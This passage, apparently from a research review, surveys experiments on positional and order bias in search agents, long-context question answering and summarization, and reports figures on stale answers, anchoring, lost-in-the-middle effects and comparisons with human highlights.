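A reader could have caught many of these errors by following the link. When a question asked for sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current answers. The error rates may be higher in ordinary conversation, because most prompts asked for a fixed verdict line at the end. In a separate check without search, adding that line made Luna 17.5 points less likely to endorse a false claim.

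### What changes when the model gets the page

In the earlier test on 50 sports claims, putting the page in the prompt removed all 14 of gemma-4-31b's errors and cut gpt-oss-20b's from 11 in 47 to 1 in 50. This is better evidence than the comparison of 6.4% with 1.3% that reading the page helps, but the prompt also left out the other nine results, some of which probably named the old club.

Comparing these results with those from the no-evidence condition suggests that the snippets can do harm. Qwen3-8b endorsed only 1 of the 50 outdated claims with no evidence, but 16 of 49 with the search menu. It may have declined to verify most claims until a snippet seemed to settle the matter. Snippets helped gemma-4-31b, which endorsed 25 of the 50 claims with no evidence. Qwen3-8b also couldn't always open the page it wanted, because the stored copies covered only about four of the ten results. That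 limit didn't affect gemma-4-31b, which never tried to open a page.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* compares showing agents the right page in their search results with giving them the decisive passage. For about 25 questions that each model had previously answered wrongly, the researchers put the right page first in the results. The agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of episodes. Putting the right page first raised the accuracy of one agent, Qwen3.5, by 22 points compared with an ordinary search. Giving it the decisive passage directly raised accuracy by about another 35 points. Increasing the number of results per search from 5 to 20 made agents more likely to find the right page, but changed accuracy by only an estimated half a point.

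The other agent, Nemotron, sometimes failed because it didn't stop searching, even though it already had the passage. The passage was in its context from the start in 51 episodes, and in 19 of them Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and then gave no answer.

As a fix, Walters and colleagues tried restating the question after each opened page. This recovered 16 of qwen3-8b's 61 failed checks but only 1 of gemma-4-31b's 22. The researchers reran only the failed checks, so a few might have passed on a second attempt anyway.

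Their layer-by-layer analysis suggests that a page is more likely to change the answer when it substantially raises the new answer's score and lowers the old one's. For example, after Anthony Gordon moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona, adding the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96 in a late layer of qwen3-8b, and the model answered Barcelona. Over the upper third of the layers, the page raised the new club's score by an average of 9.46 and lowered the old club's by 7.39 in qwen3-8b's 40 successes, compared with only 3.42 and 2.41 in its 13 failures. In gemma-4-31b's nine failures, the page hardly lowered the old club's score at all.

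This comparison of successes with failures is also correlational. The scores are rough because they track only the first token of a club's name, and in a third to a half of replies, the model began its answer with an untracked token.

### Swapping the first results

Xiao and Yu ran their order-swap test in small invented worlds of 19 to 29 documents, each typically about 18 words long. One question asks who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. On the first page of results, one snippet breaks off after "directed by Maren" and another after "directed by Ines". The agent can make three calls in total to search for or open documents.

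The order effect below is the rise in wrong answers, in percentage points, when the wrong source comes first. The last column covers only trials where the wrong source came first and the agent opened the right one.

| Model | Order effect while searching | Order effect with all evidence supplied | Wrong answers after opening the right source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 12% of 175 |
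| Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 16% of 190 |
| Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 34% of 165 |
| Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 0% of 58 |
| Fable 5 | 9.6 (uncertain) | 0.0 | 34% of 106 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% of 198 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 69% of 193 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 22% of 159 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 4% of 192 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 66% of 181 |

The researchers detected an effect of 7.6 to 66.0 points during search in nine of the ten models. Fable 5 returned so many empty responses that its true effect could have been positive or negative. When the prompt contained all the evidence, the researchers detected an effect only in Qwen3-Next.

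Opus 5 fits the description of a headline reader. It adopted the wrong answer in 43% of the 142 trials in which it didn't open the right source, and in none of the 58 in which it did. MiniMax M2.5 opened the right source in most trials but still gave the wrong answer in 66% of those, so opening more pages would not address its main problem. These results are again only correlations.

The task also gives an agent little reason to prefer the right source. If it searches once and opens the two conflicting documents, it has used all three calls and has one source for each name, so going with the first result is a way to break the tie. Each world contains three documents for the right name and two for the wrong one, but an agent sees that majority only if it finds all five. In the full-evidence condition, all five were in the prompt.

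Besides whether the agent searches, the two conditions differ in the amount of evidence, the use of snippets and what it takes to open a document. The order swap was also less exact with full evidence, because the researchers reshuffled the remaining documents for each version. GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of its search trials and about two-thirds of its full-evidence trials, which left little room for an order effect in either. The results support a strong effect of order when an agent has seen only a few snippets and documents. They don't show that searching itself causes the effect, or that order stops mattering in longer supplied texts.

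The size of the effect also depends on the rules of the test. In two earlier versions, which counted calls or arranged the first page differently, the effect for Opus 5 was 7 points in one and 36 points in the other.

### Starting from a wrong guess

The PayPal query included the name "Alex Chriss", which may have helped bring up old pages about him. Xiao and Yu studied this kind of influence in another set of invented worlds. The user asked a question, tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and asked the agent to check it. This lowered accuracy by 15.2 to 43.5 points in six of the nine models with usable results. The researchers detected no drop in Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

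The six models failed at different steps. GPT-5.6 Luna put the suggested name in 79% of its queries, up from 14% when the user suggested nothing, and evidence for the right answer appeared in its results in 20.5% of trials, down from 76%. The search tool matches words, so a query containing a name brings up documents with that name, regardless of which answer the model would otherwise give. Qwen3-Next still found the opposing evidence in 66% of trials but opened it in only 25.5%, down from 58%. MiniMax M2.5 opened it in most trials and still adopted the user's suggestion in 45% of those. Of the three, Qwen3-Next comes closest to a person who sees a headline that contradicts them and doesn't open the article.

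*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* found a similar split on real documents. Ten of Qwen3.5's answers repeated a wrong guess from earlier in the conversation. Its searches had returned the right page in eight of those ten cases, but it had opened the page in only three. Nemotron repeated a wrong guess 21 times, and its searches had not returned the right page in any of those cases.

Earlier searches can also keep an agent on the wrong path. Xiao and Yu gave agents a history of either ten unproductive search steps or ten neutral ones. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 87% of trials after the neutral history and 23.5% after the unproductive one. Seven other models showed smaller drops, of 3.6 to 17.4 points, and MiniMax showed none.

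One remedy is to tell the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis. In trials with a wrong suggestion, this instruction raised accuracy by 40 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30 for Luna and 23 for Qwen3-Next, and all three opened more of the opposing evidence. GLM-5 also gained 30.1 points, but the share of trials in which it opened opposing evidence rose by only 1.5 points, so it seems to have made better use of documents it was already opening. For MiniMax, that share rose by 7 points, but accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

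A different instruction, to read at least one source for each candidate answer, did less. It raised accuracy by 21 points for Sol, 16.5 for Luna and 11.2 for GLM-5, barely changed it for Qwen3-Next, and lowered it by 12.5 for MiniMax. The researchers treat these tests as exploratory, but they show that accuracy can fall even when an agent opens more pages, so operators should check whether an instruction improves the answers.

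### When stopping early is reasonable

Opening every result would be wasteful, because a snippet is often enough when a question concerns something that rarely changes and the snippets agree. With search, the models that Walters and colleagues tested correctly answered 97% to 100% of questions about unchanged facts, though they could probably have answered many of them without search. An agent should open at least one page when a question asks who currently holds a job or plays for a club, particularly if the snippets name two people or two clubs. It should also open a page for a question about a drug label, because the snippet seldom contains the relevant clause.

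A model can also stop partway through a text with little loss. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know When to Stop Reading*, Xie, Wang and colleagues fed texts to models in chunks and trained small classifiers on the activity of selected attention heads to detect when the model had enough information to answer. The model then answered without reading the rest. On texts of 500 to 4,000 tokens, this cut the tokens processed by about a quarter and raised accuracy by 1.3%. On texts of up to 40,000 tokens, it cut them by about a fifth and raised accuracy by 0.5%. Checking each chunk takes time, so the method generally saved time only on texts longer than about 2,000 tokens.

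These results show that a model can read less without giving worse answers, and that its internal state contains a usable signal of when it has read enough to answer. But the text it has read may not include the latest answer. The first paragraph of the ferry article is enough to answer "Pell", and it contains no sign that paragraph nine gives a different answer. A stopping rule for news would also need to account for how likely the fact is to have changed.

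## How position affects the use of text the model has been given

Once an agent opens the ferry article, paragraph nine is in its context, but the paragraph's position may still affect whether the model uses it. Few experiments have found that models treat supplied text the way headline readers treat a story, with accuracy highest for facts at the start and lower everywhere else. Many models also do well with facts at the end, and in very long contexts accuracy can be lowest for facts at the start.

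### The U-shaped curve of 2023

The phrase "lost in the middle" comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each answered by a Wikipedia paragraph. They gave each model that paragraph along with 9, 19 or 29 other passages of up to 100 tokens, which were the closest matches a search tool could find that didn't contain the answer. They then changed the position of the paragraph with the answer and kept the other passages in the same order. With 20 passages in total, accuracy was as follows.

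| Model | No passages | Right one 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Right one alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 88.3% |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 81.9% |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 83.4% |

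GPT-3.5-Turbo's results form a clear U. It did worse with the right passage in tenth place than with no passages at all. LongChat-13B comes closest to a headline reader, because it did much better with the right passage in first place than anywhere else. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct have much flatter curves, and the presence of 19 wrong passages affected them far more than the position of the right one. Even with the right passage in its best place, Claude-1.3 scored 16 points lower than with that passage alone, and MPT-30B-Instruct scored 26 points lower.

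Search results usually start with the best match, so a model might reasonably favour the first passage. To test whether this explained the pattern, Liu and colleagues shuffled the wrong passages and told the models that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the answer came first and rose slightly when it was in the middle, but the curve was still U-shaped, with accuracy lowest in the middle. The U shape also remained when they replaced the wrong passages with random ones, which made the task easier.

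A second task used random strings instead of language. The model received a list of paired strings and had to return the partner of a given one. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly at every position, while the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window fell to 45.6% at its worst position in a list of 300 pairs. When the requested string appeared before the list as well as after it, that model scored 100%, so some of the loss came from processing the list before having the question. But stating the question twice made little difference in the Wikipedia task, so the late question can't fully explain the loss there.

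These models are all several generations old. GPT-4, tested on 500 of the questions, had higher accuracy but showed the same U shape.

### Longer contexts favour the end

Tests with longer inputs soon gave different results. *HELMET* (2024) placed facts at six depths in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with facts near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with facts in the middle than at the start. Some other studies of long inputs found no loss in the middle.

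Veseli and colleagues suggested that these studies disagreed because they filled different proportions of the context window. They tested six open-weight models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. On average, the drop in accuracy for facts in the middle was strongest when the input filled no more than about half the window. Beyond that, accuracy for facts at the start fell to the level of the middle or below, while accuracy for facts at the end held up. When the window was full, Llama-3-70B reasoned best with facts at the end and worst with facts at the start, the opposite of headline reading.

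The half-window threshold doesn't seem to apply to every model, though. In the 2023 experiment, 20 passages filled nearly three-quarters of GPT-3.5-Turbo's standard window but less than a fifth of the window in its 16,000-token version. The two versions' accuracies differed by no more than 0.3 points at any position, whereas if the threshold held, the standard version should have shown a much smaller advantage for the first passage.

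A single news article fills less than 1% of a 128,000-token window. The smallest input that Veseli and colleagues gave to models with windows of that size filled 6%, or roughly 8,000 tokens, so their results for these models are more relevant to an agent that has collected many pages than to someone who pastes in one article.

In the same experiments, when a model correctly answered the question about a stated fact, it also got the paired reasoning question right 72% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. When it got the stated fact wrong, the figure was 35% to 52%, which is no better than guessing. In the puzzles where models had found the fact, its position had much less effect on their reasoning, and for some models almost none. Position therefore seems to affect mainly whether a model finds a fact, and much less how it uses the fact. This is a correlation, but it suggests a useful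 check for the ferry article. If a model answers "Pell", we can ask it what the last paragraph reports.

### Position inside the network

The conductance study by Rahimi and colleagues used ten-word windows and covered four older or smaller models: GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. In the early layers, the last two positions had 30% to 40% of the total importance, when an even spread would have given them 20%. Their share grew with depth, and in the final layer almost all the importance was on the last word. The first two positions had more than 25% in the early layers of Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, but less in later layers.

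These patterns were nearly identical across eight ordinary texts and one with its words scrambled, so they don't depend on what a text means. They did vary by type of word. Words such as "the" and "of" mattered more near the end, while nouns and verbs kept more of their importance near the start. The middle positions also lost importance with 50-word windows, as in the U-shaped curve.

A model scores the next token using only the list of numbers at the last position, so anything it uses from earlier words must have reached that position by the final layer. The growth in scores towards the end therefore doesn't mean that the model has dropped the earlier words. The early layers are more informative, and there the opening had a small advantage.

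### Good positions help wrong passages too

Most position tests surround one right passage with harmless filler. Real search results also contain passages that look relevant and suggest a wrong answer. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, tested whether position affects these in the same way. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means retrieving passages and adding them to a model's prompt.)

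They first measured how distracting each wrong passage was. They gave a model the question and only that passage, and told it to decline if the passage didn't contain the answer. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answered anyway, and they called passages that scored above 0.8 hard distractors.

With one right passage and four weak distractors, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 80.8% when the right passage came first, 79.0% when it came second and 82.7% when it came last, which is a very shallow U. When the researchers instead moved a hard distractor among weak ones, the model had a 36% to 44% probability of giving an unsupported answer with the hard distractor at either end, and 28% to 34% with it in the middle. The positions that make the model more likely to use a right passage therefore also make it more likely to be misled by a wrong one.

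In real search results, the two effects largely cancelled out. With the better retrievers, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten results. The researchers then arranged the top five passages in several ways, but no arrangement did significantly better than a random order. With the best-ranked passages in the model's favoured positions, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.7%, compared with 71.0% for a random order, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 74.3%, compared with 74.6%.

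This is good evidence that developers can't gain much by reordering search results. It's weaker evidence that order doesn't matter for individual answers, because gains and losses can cancel out in the average. The ferry article has both effects, because its headline, which is a hard distractor, and the correction in its last paragraph are both in good positions.

### More pages, lower accuracy

Models can also do badly with long documents for reasons that have little to do with position. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 15,000 questions written by people about 5,859 PDF files, including financial reports, research papers and manuals. The researchers tested nine models on 1,452 of the questions, giving them images of the pages that contain the answer, then of three pages chosen by a retriever, then of every page.

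| Model | Correct pages only | Three retrieved pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.1% | 37.1% | 28.2% |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 73.9% | 66.4% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 51.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0% | 59.4% | 56.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 64.6% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2% | 74.9% | 78.9% |
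| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7% | 74.9% | 79.1% |

Five of the nine models did worse with all the pages than with three. The difference for GPT-5.5 was too small to distinguish from zero, and only GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 clearly did better. On questions about tables and complex layouts, having every page raised these three models' scores by 5 to 8 points for documents of up to 100 pages, but by only 1.6 to 3.5 points for longer documents.

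Their gains are probably somewhat overstated. The three retrieved pages for these models came from a retriever that found 83% of the correct pages, while the one used for the other six models found 88%. Since the three models lost 35 to 39 points when a correct page was missing, the weaker retriever could account for one or two points of the gain.

The results show that many models have trouble selecting the right evidence from a long document. They don't show that models favour openings, because the researchers did not vary where the answer was. For documents longer than eight pages, the models also processed the pages in batches and then combined the findings, so they never had the full document in one context. Page 90 of a report could have been the first page of its batch. A model with no position bias could still do worse with more pages, because each extra page is another chance to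 pick the wrong table.

The two Gemini models made errors of this kind even when given only three pages. When those pages included all the correct ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored 25.9 points lower than with the correct pages alone, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.9 points lower. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it, whereas a headline reader never reads the correct page.

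### When the title contradicts the body

The most literal test of the comparison with headline readers would be to give a model articles whose title or first paragraph contradicts the body, and count how often it repeats each version. No published experiment appears to have done this.

The closest study is *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), which varied the tone of headlines about the same event. The researchers wrote several headlines for each of 60 events, half real and half invented, and asked four Chinese models to rate each event's severity on a five-point scale. Compared with a neutral headline, an emotional one with an approximate number raised the ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and a positive one lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. The models also rated the emotional headlines as more misleading than the neutral ones, but their severity ratings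 still shifted.

Zhou and Zhang found that the article's body matters more than the headline once a model has both. Adding the body reduced the headline's effect on severity by 54% to 80%, though some of the effect remained in all four models. We can't tell whether the remaining effect comes from the headline's position, its wording or its status as a title, because the design didn't separate them. Titles can also affect the reading of charts, though the effect in *The Plot Thickens* (2025) was very small. Titles that hinted at a chart's findings lowered accuracy by 0.06 standard deviations compared with neutral ones.

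In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) tested direct contradictions in pairs of sentences rather than articles, such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." Ding measured how likely each day was as the next word after "To confirm, the meeting is on". In a control version, the first sentence gave Thursday as the day of a dinner, so "Thursday" still appeared in the context but didn't refer to the meeting.

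In eight of nine open models, the corrected statement raised the odds of the old value against the new one by a factor of about 1.8 to 10 over the control. A model could still favor the new value after such an increase. If the odds of "Thursday" against "Monday" were 1 to 50 in the control, a tenfold increase would raise them only to 1 to 5. The result shows that an earlier claim can keep some influence even when an explicit correction comes right after it. The old value always came first, so the experiment can't show whether coming first made it more persistent.

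A proper test with articles would need to move the false claim as well as the correction. For example, "Ruth Pell will stay on as head of Norwick Ferries" could be the headline in one version, the first paragraph in another and a sentence in the middle in a third, with the same correction in each. If the model answered "Pell" more often when the sentence was the headline than when it was the first paragraph, being a headline would matter. If the model made more errors in both of those versions than in the third, being at the start would matter.

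### Models of late 2026

Newer models can still fail to use text in the middle of a context, at least when it is surrounded by similar text. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including four recent Chinese flagships, on a school mathematics problem placed either at the end or in the middle of other material. The table compares the four flagships' accuracy in a 64,000-token context full of solved problems with their accuracy in an 8,000-token context full of unsolved ones.

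| Model | Solved problems: end | Solved problems: middle | Unsolved problems: end | Unsolved problems: middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% | 100% | 68% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% | 100% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | 96% | 98% | 78% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% | 100% | 64% |

On solved problems, three of the four models did about as well in the middle as at the end. The fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, lost 32 points in the middle, compared with 88 for its predecessor, MiMo-v2-Flash. On unsolved problems, all four models lost at least 20 points in the middle, even though the context was much shorter. Each figure comes from only 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

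Models may lose accuracy among unsolved problems more because they answer the wrong problem than because they fail to find information. When the problem was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to one of the other problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Adding a copy of the problem at the end of an 8,000-token context brought all nine models within 4 points of their normal accuracy. When the filler was unrelated prose of that length, the five older models had almost the same accuracy with the problem in the middle as at the end. Zhang and colleagues did not test the start of the context, so their results can't show whether any of these models favour openings.

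The effect of position also depends on the task. *MGAL* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, found the usual drop in performance in the middle of the text for tasks about words and paragraphs. But when the task was to fill in a missing sentence, most models did best in the middle, probably because they relied on simple cues such as connecting words and repeated phrases.

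Position alone is unlikely to make a current model answer "Pell" when it is given a short article. When Xiao and Yu put all their short documents in the prompt, swapping the conflicting ones had a detectable effect in only one of ten models. The ferry article's correction is also in paragraph nine, at the end, where models usually make good use of text. The correction is more likely to go unused if an agent has collected dozens of similar articles about Norwick Ferries and the one that mentions Gath is in the middle.

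## Which parts of a document reach the summary

A model asked to summarize the ferry article has to select facts as well as rewrite them, whereas a question such as "Who runs Norwick Ferries?" specifies which fact to find. The model doesn't select and rewrite in separate steps, but either can go wrong without the other. A summary could describe Ruth Pell's plans accurately and still mislead by leaving out her resignation, which is the selection error a headline reader would make.

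### When favouring the opening is an error

The opening of a news story usually matters most, so *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra, 2024) calls a model biased only when it draws on some part of the source more than human summaries do. By this standard, a model is biased if it favours the endings of news stories, but not if it favours the openings as much as people do.

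To measure the bias, they match each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the article, divide the article into ten segments, and calculate how much of the summary comes from each. They do the same for human summaries and compare the two distributions using the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of moving that would turn one into the other. If human summaries take 60% of their sentences from the first segment and 40% from the second, and a model takes 80% and 20%, a fifth of the model's sentences would have to move one segment, for a distance of 0.2. If the model instead takes 60% from the first segment, 20% from the second and 20% from the tenth, a fifth would have to move eight segments, for a distance of 1.6.

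These distances are averages over many articles. A model could match human summaries perfectly on this measure and still leave out paragraph nine of the ferry article, because few news stories put their most important fact at the end.

### Models of 2023 and 2024

Ravaut and colleagues traced the word pairs in summaries by six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, back to ten collections of source texts, such as news, online posts, chats and scientific papers. In eight of the ten collections, human summaries drew disproportionately on the opening. The models generally drew on the first 20% of the source even more than people did. The distribution of word pairs differed detectably between models and people in 51 of 55 combinations of model and collection.

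Part of this difference arose because the models' context windows held only 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, so the models never received the end of some long documents. But the difference was also striking in two collections of texts short enough to fit in the window: Reddit posts, and XSum, a set of news articles with very short summaries. When the researchers counted only text that fit, the models drew most on the first and last tenths of that text, a pattern much like the U-shaped curve for answering questions.

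Model summaries also tended to resemble the human ones less when the human summary drew on later parts of the source. For CNN/DailyMail news stories, the correlation between how late that material appeared and how many word pairs the two summaries shared ranged from −0.16 to −0.32, depending on the model. On the shorter texts, scores for whether the source supported the summary didn't decline this way, which suggests that the models selected different facts but didn't misstate them more often. Since nobody moved facts within an article to test the effect of position, it's also possible that articles whose human summaries draw on later material are harder to summarize the way a person would.

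Chhabra and colleagues found a smaller problem. On two news collections, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and the smaller Dolly-v2 drew on roughly the same parts of articles as people did. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also did so on Reddit posts, but Dolly-v2 did not. BART, an older kind of summarization model, was far from the human pattern on all four collections. Both studies included CNN/DailyMail, but their results there don't necessarily conflict, because a statistical test on many word pairs can detect a difference too small to matter much.

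On XSum, nearly all the models favoured the opening of the article. The dataset's human summaries are only one or two sentences long, but they draw fairly evenly on articles of up to 286 sentences. Chhabra and colleagues suggest that a model with room for only one sentence tends to pick one from the start. If so, models are most likely to read like headline readers when someone asks for a very short summary of a long document.

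This wouldn't necessarily show up in standard quality scores. On XSum, the models whose positions differed most from the human pattern tended to have the highest word overlap with the human summaries (a correlation of about 0.89). On Reddit posts, the relationship was reversed (about −0.89).

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) also found a small preference for openings. On a scale where 1 means identical, the summaries' average similarity to the source was 0.828–0.860 for the beginning, 0.822–0.842 for the middle and 0.820–0.840 for the end. The beginning led by at least 5% in only 4.0–7.6% of summaries. These figures include no comparison with human summaries, so even this small preference may be appropriate.

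### Changing the order of whole articles

When a model summarizes several articles together, researchers can change the order of the articles without changing their text. Ma (2025) did this in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, using 120 news articles about abortion in 40 sets. Each set had one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral article, all of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized every set in all six orders, with instructions to represent all sides fairly in 150 to 220 words.

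Ma then compared each summary with each of its three source articles. An article's BERTScore, which measures its similarity in meaning to the summary, was higher when the article came first.

| Article's stance | Gain from being first instead of second | Gain from being first instead of third | Effect size (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports abortion rights | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0.072 |
| Neutral | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.071 |
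| Opposes abortion rights | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.038 |

Position accounted for about 4% to 7% of the variation in scores, which is what the effect size measures. This probably understates how much order matters for any one set, because the rest of the variation includes differences between the articles. The second and third positions didn't differ detectably, so this was a primacy effect without the advantage for the last position that many question-answering tests have found.

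Two other measures showed no significant effect. ROUGE-L measures how much of the source's word sequence the summary shares, and SummaC estimates whether the source supports the summary's statements. Ma attributes this result to the model adopting the vocabulary and framing of the first article without copying its sentences. That's plausible, but SummaC scores were low throughout and barely changed with position, as Ma acknowledges, so the experiment can't rule out that the choice of facts changed too. The experiment also covers only one model and one topic.

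### What survives when space runs out

Position is only one thing that can make a fact salient. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes, Schlötterer et al., 2025) studies what models treat as important by having 13 of them summarize the same documents in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. As the limit shrinks, a model has to drop facts, and it presumably keeps the ones it treats as most important. The documents were abstracts of clinical trials, sections of research papers in two fields, and transcripts of meetings.

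For each type of document, the researchers listed typical questions and measured how much of the full answer a summary kept. The table shows some of the results for 50-word summaries of trial abstracts and for extracts of similar length from the start of the abstracts.

| Question | Opening of the abstract | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the main focus of the study? | 68% | 77% | 80% |
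| What condition does it address? | 69% | 65% | 69% |
| What was the study's design or setting? | 23% | 27% | 25% |
| What was the main outcome? | 11% | 62% | 60% |
| What are the implications or recommendations? | 21% | 74% | 73% |

The opening of an abstract gives the topic but rarely the result. Both models' 50-word summaries included much of the result and its implications, so the models can't have summarized only the opening. The abstracts averaged only 290 words, though, so this is not evidence about long documents.

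The 13 models made similar choices, and models from the same family didn't consistently agree with each other more than with models from other families. Their choices only weakly matched people's priorities. When 18 experts rated how important each question was, the correlation between their ratings and the models' summaries averaged 0.24, and the highest was 0.35. For example, all three physicians gave a trial's statistical results the top rating of 5, but the summaries' coverage of those results corresponded to a rating of about 2.5.

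We shouldn't read too much into the 0.24, because the experts didn't agree closely with each other. The average correlation between them was 0.60 for meetings but only 0.16 for astrophysics. They also rated types of question without writing any summaries. The comparison used the 200-word summaries, which have room for most of a trial abstract and so require less selection. A random baseline with the same length limits scored 0.22, almost as high as the average model.

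Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters to an LLM?*, applied a similar method to individual words. Seven models each wrote ten summaries, 10 to 100 words long, of each of 3,000 news stories and 919 dialogues. A word's importance score is the fraction of the ten summaries that contain it. Names and main events scored highest. About half of all scores were 0.1, meaning the word appeared in only one summary.

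The researchers also calculated the average position of the important words, from 0 at the start of a text to 1 at the end. For the models, these words were moderately skewed towards the start, but less than for a baseline that counted only words from the opening, which averaged 0.228 on news. The skew was strongest in news, as we would expect from the inverted pyramid. However, counting words can't show whether a summary gets the facts right. "Pell" would probably score highly for the ferry article whether the summaries said she was staying or had resigned.

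### Comparing models with readers who highlight

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compares models with human readers more directly. Both researchers work for Glasp, a company that lets people highlight passages on web pages. They took 120 pages that people had highlighted for their own purposes, had 18 models rank every sentence on each page by importance, and kept the top fifth of each ranking.

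If a model ranked sentences purely by how early they appear, its ranking would have a correlation of 1 with the order of the document. The highest correlation for any of the 18 models was 0.61. Some models occasionally returned the sentences in their original order, but none did so consistently. Llama 3.1 8B did so most often, on 24 of 109 pages. The models therefore don't rank sentences by position alone, though a correlation of 0.61 would still allow a considerable preference for early sentences.

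The overlap between different models' choices gives a better idea of how much position contributes. On a typical page of 70 sentences, each model or reader picks 14. The table compares GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 with two readers.

| | Two models | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in common | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| Expected from position and length | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Beyond that | 2.8 | 0.6 |

The researchers calculated the expected overlap by randomly replacing each chosen sentence with one of similar length from a similar place on the page. Position and length can account for about two-thirds of the sentences the two models shared, but not for the other 2.8. If both models had taken the first 14 sentences, they would have shared all 14, and position would have explained the whole overlap.

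The models favored the opening more than the readers did. Sentences that only models chose were longer than those that only readers chose, and came earlier by about 12% of the page's length on average. Among sentences of similar position and length, none of 11 surface features, such as first-person words, reliably separated the models' choices from the readers'.

The gap between models and readers is probably smaller than it looks in the table. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agreed more than most pairs of models did. Their agreement beyond what position and length explain was about five times that of two readers, compared with 2.3 times for the typical pair. The models were also told to look for important sentences, while readers highlighted whatever they liked. Many readers marked more than 14 sentences, so the researchers kept a random selection of their marks but the top of each model's ranking.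 Randomly selecting from the two models' choices too halved their lead in agreement over the readers.

That paper's title also understates how much models resemble readers. A companion paper, *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026), found that GPT-5.4 kept 38.4% of the sentences that readers marked most, compared with 19.9% of unmarked sentences with a similar position and length on the same page. A single reader matched the other readers' choices about as well as GPT-5.4 did. Taking the opening of the page had no advantage on this measure, while a word-counting method from 1958 achieved about half of GPT-5.4's result.

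This seems to contradict the weak match that Trienes and colleagues found. Nakayashiki and Watanabe suggest that the difference may come from the kind of human judgement, the task given to the models or the control for position, but leave the matter open. The results may be compatible, because if two readers share only 0.6 sentences beyond what position and length predict, a model can do as well as a typical reader and still match people weakly.

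People favour early sentences too. The average highlight on these pages was 41% of the way down, compared with 50% for an even spread. In *More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) combined the rankings of seven recent models with each sentence's position to predict what readers highlight. They scored predictions by average precision, which is higher when the highlighted sentences rank near the top. Position alone scored 0.25, the best single model 0.37 and the combination 0.39.

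Most of that last gain probably comes from combining models rather than adding position. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) had tested the two separately in August with five models. Adding position to the combined ranking raised the score from 0.356 to 0.363, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. One likely reason is that the models' rankings already reflect position.

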